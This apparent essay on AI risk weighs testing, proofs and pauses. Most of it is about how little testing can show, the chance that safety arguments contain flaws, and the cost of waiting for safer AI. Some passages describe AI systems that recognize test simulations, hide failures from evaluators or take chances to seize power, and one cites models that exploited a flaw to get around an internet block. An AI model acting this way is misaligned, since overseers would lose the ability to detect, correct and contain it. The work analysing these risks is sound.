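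An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can be more optimistic, but most of their confidence then comes from that earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million. One set of prior beliefs that would justify this conclusion already gave the program a 46 percent chance of running that long, so the test added only four percentage points.

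A developer might try to justify such trust by pointing to a good record with earlier products. If n products out of n have met a standard, and we start with no opinion about the developer, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that chance is about 92 percent. To reduce the chance of failure to one in a million, the developer would need about a million successes. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

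### When test hours are cheap

AI developers can accumulate three billion hours of operation much faster than aircraft makers could. A million copies of a model running at once would each need 3,000 hours, or about four months. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in their 2011 review that faster and cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible.

The gain is smaller if the developer also plans to release a million copies. At one failure per billion hours for each copy, a million copies would produce a failure about every six weeks. To keep their combined rate below one failure per billion hours, each copy would have to be a million times more reliable, and testing a million copies at once would again take 340,000 years. Developers could shorten the test by running many more copies than they release, or by running them faster than in real use.

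But however many tests developers run, the results apply only to conditions like those in the tests. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to use a program's record in one environment to calculate its reliability in another. Suppose that in real use, one hour in a million offers an AI a genuine opportunity to seize power, and that it takes one such opportunity in a hundred. Its failure rate is one in 100 million hours, ten times the limit of one in a billion. If the tests never include a genuine opportunity, even four centuries of testing won't reveal the danger. With a million copies in use, the first attempt would come after about four days on average.

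Giving a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe is too dangerous for a test. Testers can simulate such an opportunity, but the model may recognize the simulation, as some models already appear to do.

The 2011 review names two further sources of doubt that matter more as tests become easier to run: the test harness, which is the software that stages each test, and the oracle, which decides whether the result was right. An oracle that misses one failure in ten at random does little harm, because testers can make up for it by running about 11 percent more tests. But if the oracle misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of tests will reveal that kind. A person judging the work of a superintelligence might well miss every failure that the system tried to hide.

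Recent statistical work on AI testing has the same strengths and limits. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that naturalists could use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. The adapted method gives an upper bound on the chance that an AI system's next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. A developer can check this bound after every test and stop as soon as it is low enough, whereas stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary statistical bound.

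Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI agents writing software, where it gave tighter upper bounds on how often new kinds of failure occur than simpler methods did. This is useful for ordinary releases, since developers otherwise have to guess when they have tested enough. But the basic guarantee assumes that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the tasks after release. An extension allows for differences that the developer knows about, but nobody knows in advance how the first superintelligence's situation will differ from its tests. The method also doesn't bound how bad the failures are, and after n tests without any failure, no valid method can put the bound on their frequency much below 3 / n.

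### Why backup systems don't solve the problem

Engineers often achieve very low failure rates by combining parts that are only moderately reliable. Butler and Finelli examined a software version of this, in which three teams write separate programs for the same task and the programs vote on each result. The system fails only if at least two programs are wrong at once. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is about a one in 100 million chance of failure per hour.

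If the failures aren't independent, the chance could be as high as 1 percent per hour. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of one program. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too, even if the teams that wrote them never spoke.

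Tests could in principle show that failures are independent, but Butler and Finelli found that the tests would take too long. They imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, testers could run the system for a hundred years and probably never see it happen. Anyone who took that result as evidence of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of a thousand.

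The same applies to safeguards around a superintelligence, even if it isn't looking for one trick to defeat them all. Testers could know very little about how often the safeguards would all fail together, even if each had a good record.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

When tests can't show that a risk is low enough, the case for safety has to rest partly on theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that a calculated risk is the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

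P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose that experts calculate a risk of one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Even if it is flawed, a catastrophe is unlikely, so we put its chance in that case at one in a thousand too. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

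or about one in a million, which is a thousand times the experts' figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. If they improved their figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

Uncertainty about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is already one in a billion, almost any other plausible figure is higher. Ord and colleagues also accept that their own argument might be wrong. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that people should take the experts' figure at face value, the risk would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times what the experts calculated.

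A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is only a rough guide, since a safety case for a superintelligence would presumably get far more attention than an average medical paper. But attention doesn't guarantee that someone will notice a mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider that exploded during a test in 2007. Its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and the mistake went unnoticed in four engineering reviews.

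For AI, the most contentious number in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A flaw in the physics behind a collider's safety argument would remove a reason to think the machine safe, without making it likely to destroy the Earth. MIRI's researchers believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone unless somebody had solved a very hard problem. They might put the chance of catastrophe after a flawed argument at 90 percent, which makes the total risk in the example about 0.09 percent. Someone who thinks AI is safe by default might say one in a million, which makes the total about two in a billion. The two sides could agree about the quality of a safety case and still have estimates that differ by a factor of nearly half a million.

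Ord and colleagues divide a risk argument into three parts that can each go wrong:

- The theory is the general scientific background. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody knew about radioactivity, which generates additional heat.
- The model applies the theory to a particular case. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They knew the relevant theory but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.
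- The calculation works out what the model implies. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though the arithmetic is simple and a mistake can kill.

If a calculation's correctness doesn't depend on the other two parts, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation)

A safety argument for a superintelligence would need a theory of how training shapes an AI's aims, a model of the particular system and its surroundings, and a calculation of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory and the model each have a 90 percent chance of being adequate, and the calculation has a 99 percent chance of being correct. The argument then has about an 80 percent chance of being sound. Making the calculation certain to be correct would raise this only to 81 percent, so effort would be far better spent on the theory or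 the model.

A second, independent argument can help much more. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Using the figures from the first example, the total risk falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments this way. They argued that any microscopic black hole would evaporate, that a black hole that didn't evaporate could not lose its electric charge, and that even if both arguments failed, the survival of certain dense stars still limited the danger.

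The improvement depends on how independent the arguments are. Even a one in 10,000 chance of a single flaw that ruined both would raise the total risk fiftyfold, to about one in ten million. In an AI safety case, a developer could draw on tests, an examination of the model's internal workings and restrictions around it. But a mistaken belief that the model wasn't capable of deception could undermine all three.

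Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world as dropping it, so the two risks cancel. People who worry about superintelligence do offer a mechanism, so the risks of building it and not building it don't cancel automatically. Ord and colleagues also say that a remaining chance of error can be acceptable if it is small enough for the stakes. Their formula allows someone to demonstrate that a risk is low, but never that it is zero.

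### What a proof covers

Littlewood and Strigini saw two problems with using mathematical proof to show that software is safe. The proof might contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description of the software, which might not match the actual software. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce the first problem, and the large proofs of 2026 support this prediction.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AI wrote the proof in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after running it through several independent checkers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community blog, 2026). A month earlier, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) had announced a computer-checked proof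 of the classification of finite simple groups, a result that had taken about 100 mathematicians some 15,000 pages. Most of the errors it exposed in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, but 34 needed more serious attention. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, whose published proof was wrong even though the theorem was true (Cook, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, 2026). Similarly, finding a flaw in a safety argument wouldn't show that the system was dangerous.

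Proof checkers have bugs too. In July 2026 somebody published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem, and Openwall (2026) reported that both Lean's own checker and an independent one had accepted it. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, a single proof can exploit a bug in one checker and an unrelated bug in another. Two checkers whose accidental errors are independent may therefore still fail together when someone sets out to fool both. Developers fixed the bug within days. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how they began to build checkers that come with proofs of their own correctness. One of these checkers helped confirm the Riemann proof.

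Better checkers can't solve Littlewood and Strigini's second problem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a small example. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation that doesn't exclude it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A person who knows the theorem can spot this mistake, but longer statements are harder to check. According to Xena, just stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Lean's standard library.

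A proof that a superintelligence was safe would first need a precise statement of what "safe" means, covering everything the system might do to people and everything they value. Nobody has written one. The proof would also need a description of the computer and the world around it, and a real computer can differ from its description. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a mismatch inside the proof assistant Lean. By the formal definition of one text operation, the result should have been empty, but the compiled program returned the whole text. A correct proof about the definition would therefore not have predicted what the program did.

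Proof can still establish narrower claims, such as that one program can't read another's memory as long as the hardware works as described. Several such proofs could make a system much harder to misuse or escape from. They would remove most of the risk of calculation errors, leaving the theory and the model as the main sources of doubt.

### Deciding without a demonstration

The 2011 review leaves three options for a system that nobody can show to be safe enough. People can deploy it with limited confidence, refuse to deploy it, or openly relax the requirement as a political choice about acceptable risk. Butler and Finelli called much the same choice a "terrible bind".

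People who choose the first option can at least be honest about their confidence. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can make a strong claim with little confidence or a weaker one with more. The developer might claim that a system poses no risk from hackers, or only that the probability of losing more than a certain number of lives is below some percentage. The second claim is less reassuring but easier to support, and it lets a regulator see what risk the developer is asking people to accept.

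The third option makes that choice public. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that nobody can derive an acceptable failure rate for AI from engineering alone, and compares setting that rate to setting a speed limit. When society sets a speed limit, it accepts the accidents that still happen in return for faster travel.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested looser requirements specifically for the beginning of a system's working life. This makes sense for an aircraft, because engineers learn from a new design's failures and regulators can demand more as evidence accumulates. But a superintelligence may be most dangerous at the beginning, and nobody could tighten the requirement after an irreversible catastrophe. Relaxing the requirement to a one in 10,000 chance of extinction, which testing might be able to demonstrate, would also mean accepting 800,000 expected deaths.

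In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini also described a way to avoid the choice, by designing a system's surroundings so that people need to depend on it less. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed greater reliability had to get it from separate safeguards. AI developers could similarly keep a model away from weapons, power grids and its own training. This is a good reason to prefer systems with limited powers, but the approach helps with a superintelligence only if the safeguards would still work against it.

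Both sides of the AI dispute can cite these results. Yampolskiy can argue that nobody should build a superintelligence because nobody can demonstrate a near-zero risk, while a developer can argue from the same premise that regulators shouldn't ask for a demonstration. The developer's argument has a precedent in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people were citing work like theirs to defend the existing rules for flight software. These people argued that regulators had been right to certify aircraft without a demonstration, since nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

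Neither conclusion follows without a further premise about who has the burden of proof. The developer's version is weaker, because the difficulty of measuring a danger is no evidence that the danger is small. But Yampolskiy's version also claims too much if it treats the difficulty as permanent. Littlewood and Strigini deny setting a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, although readers often attribute to them a limit of about one in 10,000 or 100,000. They say the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and moves as people learn more. They wanted engineers to design systems that are easier to check and to keep better records, including of how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

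Being unable to prove that the chance of catastrophe is near zero does not change that chance. Someone who estimates it at one in a million can't prove that figure, and has to decide whether the evidence from further delay would be worth what people would lose by waiting.

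## What it costs to wait for near-certainty

While people wait for near-certainty that a superintelligence is safe, they go without the benefits a safe one would bring. If it could have cured diseases, some people will die of those diseases in the meantime. Other existential risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, continue, and developers who don't wait gain an advantage over those who do. How much these losses matter depends heavily on whether future people count morally.

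### Counting future people, or only living ones

In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, if future people count as much as living ones, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for each second that humanity puts off settling nearby galaxies. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody could delay technology by more than decades. Losing ten million years out of a billion loses only 1 percent of the future, so he concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. On this view, the main reason to hurry is that some other catastrophe might end the future during the wait.

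Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are alive now, and reaches a very different result. He rejects the comparison of superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would find treatments for ageing, so that everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years, while people today have about 40 years left on average. If launching a superintelligence kills everyone with probability p, launching it now gives people more expected years than never launching it when

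(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever p is below about 97 percent.

The limit is so high mainly because of the 1,400 years. If a superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent. That is still millions of times higher than the limits Russell proposed.

Adding up years of life also ignores who gets them. A policy certain to kill 97 percent of people would increase the total if the other 3 percent each lived for 1,400 years, but hardly anyone would accept it. Bostrom does not recommend taking a 97 percent risk. In a later version of the model, he gives extra years less weight the longer a life already is. With the weighting he takes from health economics, a 1,400-year life counts about 14 times as much as a 40-year one, instead of 35 times. That change alone lowers the limit only to about 93 percent.

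In an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would use the paper's calculation to justify acceleration even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that counting only existing people may be part of a more plausible view and is therefore worth studying separately. Bostrom also points out that, among people alive today, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, who lose less by waiting for better odds.

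### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. In his first model, they choose how long to use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. People should stop using the AI when

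v = g / δ

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. If δ is 1 percent, g / δ is 10, and people should use the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. If δ is 2 percent, g / δ is only 5, so life is already too valuable to justify the risk, and they should not use the AI at all. Jones made up both risks for illustration.

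How long v takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk.

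Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. The table shows the highest chance of extinction people should accept. For the columns with longer lives, Jones assumes that AI halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| What each doubling of consumption adds to welfare | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
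|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, unlimited wealth justifies hardly more risk than 10 percent growth does, because consumption can provide only so much welfare. Longer lives justify much more risk. Both the gain and the risk are then in years of life, so the gain does not lose its value the way extra consumption does.

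One of Jones's results seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument for patience. When Jones gives the distant future more weight, the acceptable risk in the middle row (with unlimited consumption and longer lives) rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would also live longer. But this assumes a society that refuses the gamble never gets the longer lives. If ordinary medicine would produce them a century later, the future would lose only a century of benefits by refusing, and Bostrom's argument would apply again.

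Jones says it may be best to delay using AI until the risk is lower, but he leaves this option out of his model. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to allow pauses. After a programming error was corrected in 2025, the extended model showed that pausing is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks.

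### Whether the choice is now or never

Yudkowsky calls "now or never" a false dichotomy in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online supplement to his book with Soares. The two would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built minds smarter than its own, but they want people to take the time to do it properly. They argue that rushing wouldn't save the dying, because a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill them too. In the meantime, researchers could keep looking for cures with help from specialized AI, and people could have their brains preserved after death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Yudkowsky adds that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

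This is a good answer to a calculation that compares launching now with never launching. But the alternatives vary in quality. Medical research is already saving lives, while nobody has revived a person from a preserved brain. The claim that haste saves no one also depends on the probability of catastrophe. If it is 95 percent, an immediate launch would very probably kill the people it was meant to save. If it is 5 percent, the launch would probably save many people from dying of old age, and some of them could die during a delay.

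### A rule for when to stop waiting

A more useful calculation compares launching this year with launching next year. Let p be the present risk that a superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe, and let Δ be the amount by which another year of safety work would lower it. Let b be the chance of losing everything to another cause during that year, and suppose that a safe superintelligence would remove this background risk. Launching now succeeds with probability 1 − p. Waiting a year succeeds with probability (1 − b) × (1 − p + Δ), which is higher when

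Δ > b × (1 − p) / (1 − b)

When AI risk and background risk are both small, people should wait as long as AI risk falls by more each year than the yearly background risk. If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, people should wait until the yearly fall in AI risk drops to about 0.1 percentage points.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) derived a similar rule and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to accept even larger risks. Sharing safety techniques might therefore not always reduce the danger, presumably because someone who would otherwise have held back might launch a safer design.

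People who count only the living can use the same rule with a different loss. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.75 percent of living people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, b is 0.75 percent. Bostrom uses a higher death rate of 2.5 percent, or one in 40, to match the 40 years people have left on average.

If AI risk falls by a fixed fraction f of itself each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to roughly b / (b + f). The table uses an assumed annual fall of a tenth (f = 0.1).

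| Yearly loss from waiting | Launch once AI risk is below about | Wait if risk starts at 10% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 22 years | 38 years | 44 years |
| 0.75% (present death rate) | 7% | 4 years | 19 years | 25 years |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | 20% | None | 9 years | 15 years |

In every row, the launch happens at a risk far above the limits that Kent and Russell discussed, but in most rows it should come only after a long delay. Someone who shares MIRI's view that the danger is above 90 percent should wait 15 years or more, even if only people alive today count.

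Bostrom's figure of 2.5 percent probably overstates the annual death rate in the first years of waiting. Fewer than 1 percent of people die each year because so much of the world's population is young. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so the right delay for someone who counts only them is between the delays in the last two rows.

The speed of safety progress matters as much as the death rate. With Bostrom's death rate and a starting risk of 50 percent, launching at once is best under his formula if the risk falls each year by only 1 percent of its current level, because so many people would die before AI became much safer. If the risk halves each year, the best delay is about four years. If it falls by 90 percent a year, the best delay is less than two years, because most of the risk is soon gone.

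Suppose AI risk starts at 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, while the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. People who follow the rule launch after 22 years, with a total chance of catastrophe of 3.1 percent, including the background risk they ran while waiting. People who insist on an AI risk below one in a million have to wait 110 years. By then, the background risk alone has given them a 10.4 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than if they had launched on the first day.

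They could improve this by reducing the other dangers directly. With a background risk of 0.01 percent a year, they would wait 44 years under the rule and launch at an AI risk of 0.1 percent. Bostrom makes a similar point about medicine. If people became confident that treatments would slow ageing by 90 percent within five years, most could reasonably wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence. Spending on vaccines, arms control and ordinary medical research therefore makes it less dangerous to wait for safer AI.

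Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, when researchers can study that system and use it in their work. He recommends moving quickly to that stage and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would stop development much earlier. Scher and colleagues argue that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train another. Bostrom's plan also assumes that researchers can examine the system without giving it a chance to escape.

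### What proposed and actual pauses ask for

Policies that people call a pause range from a few days to several decades.

| Policy | What it stops | When work may resume |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When there is scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| MIRI's draft agreement, 2025 | Large training runs, and research towards superintelligence | When several safety conditions hold, possibly after decades |
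| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Using a new frontier model for AI research inside the company | After 60 to 90 days |
| Anthropic's own commitment, November 2026 | Using a new frontier model to improve later models | After 14 days |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Training of its latest models | When it was confident in additional safeguards (after 11 days) |

None of these policies states a maximum probability of catastrophe. The 2025 statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, comes closest to a near-certainty standard. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Scientists could reach such a consensus without agreeing that the risk was zero, as they did about particle colliders. The separate condition of public support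 addresses the objection that companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it.

The draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is fewer than some well-known models of 2025 needed. It would monitor runs above 10²². Its suggested conditions for lifting the ban include a record of several years of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

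They admit that their plan would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, hurt companies and financial markets, and create some openings for authoritarian rule. It would also restrict research. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, ten years of progress would cut it by a factor of about 59,000, and inspectors who watched only large data centres could no longer enforce the ban.

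Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Hardware might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended. Repeated extensions might also make a temporary ban permanent.

At present death rates, about 20 percent of people now alive would die during a 30-year halt. If only people now alive count, the halt is worthwhile under the stopping rule only if AI risk starts above 20 percent, even if the halt removes that risk completely. If future generations also count and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, a starting risk of about 3 percent is enough. The common estimate of 10 percent falls between the two thresholds, so two people who accept it can disagree about a long halt only because they disagree about whose lives count.

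Amodei's proposal is much more modest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Researchers can learn so much from current models, he writes, that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says nobody can reduce the risk to zero, but the right choices can make it very small. He considers stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable.

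The waiting period in his second essay would not provide the year or two he asked for in the first. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up its own development. A 60-day wait after each new model delayed superintelligence by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

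The 60-day wait could easily be worthwhile. About 21 million people die in 126 days, or 0.26 percent of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence would have saved all 21 million, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would need the delay to remove only about a fortieth of it.

Critics object that such waits achieve too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland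 (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

OpenAI paused training in response to particular incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to need more. *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (Radar Digital, 2026) says that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, and that experimental models had exploited a flaw to get around a block on their internet access. A company can fix a known fault in 11 days, but it can't learn that quickly whether its methods would control a superintelligence.

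### Waiting while others carry on

A company that waits alone faces a cost that the whole world would not face if everyone waited together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that a rival launches first, with a system 10 percentage points more dangerous than the cautious company's. Ignoring other losses, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the company's own risk by more than

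0.2 × 10 / 0.8 = 2.5 percentage points

If the company's risk is 10 percent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year lowers it by only 1 percentage point, so the company should launch at once. But if an agreement cuts the chance of a rival launching to 0.5 percent a year, and the background risk is 0.1 percent, the same company should wait about 19 years. Competition can therefore matter far more than the background risk, and even an imperfect agreement could make a long delay reasonable.

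Russell has made the related point that companies can't stop on their own. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without global enforcement, it might take a couple of years for another country to catch up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

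In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers of a public statement criticizing the company cited that decision in November. The withdrawal is evidence that a strict standard is fragile when the company bound by it can also repeal it. It doesn't by itself show that competition was the reason, and the later delays show that competition doesn't prevent every voluntary precaution. But those delays lasted days or weeks, short enough for a company to keep most of its competitive position. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company would make that judgement itself.

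Governments could remove much of this pressure, but in September 2026 the American government was reluctant to do so. President Trump had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Condon reports that Trump then told journalists the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives a reason to think this could change. Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, accepts that self-improving AI could intensify the race, since the first developer to achieve it might gain an overwhelming lead. But he thinks it is more plausible than people assume that the United States and China will eventually agree not to build superintelligence. If progress is gradual, leaders will be able to see the danger in existing systems instead of having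 to extrapolate. This depends on having enough time between the first convincing evidence and the first system that could cause a catastrophe.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, without waiting for that evidence, and then negotiate a slowdown. The pause is partly meant to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American developers resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Under that plan, even people who think safety needs many more years of work would eventually accept a launch without near-certainty, because they would expect the alternative to be worse.
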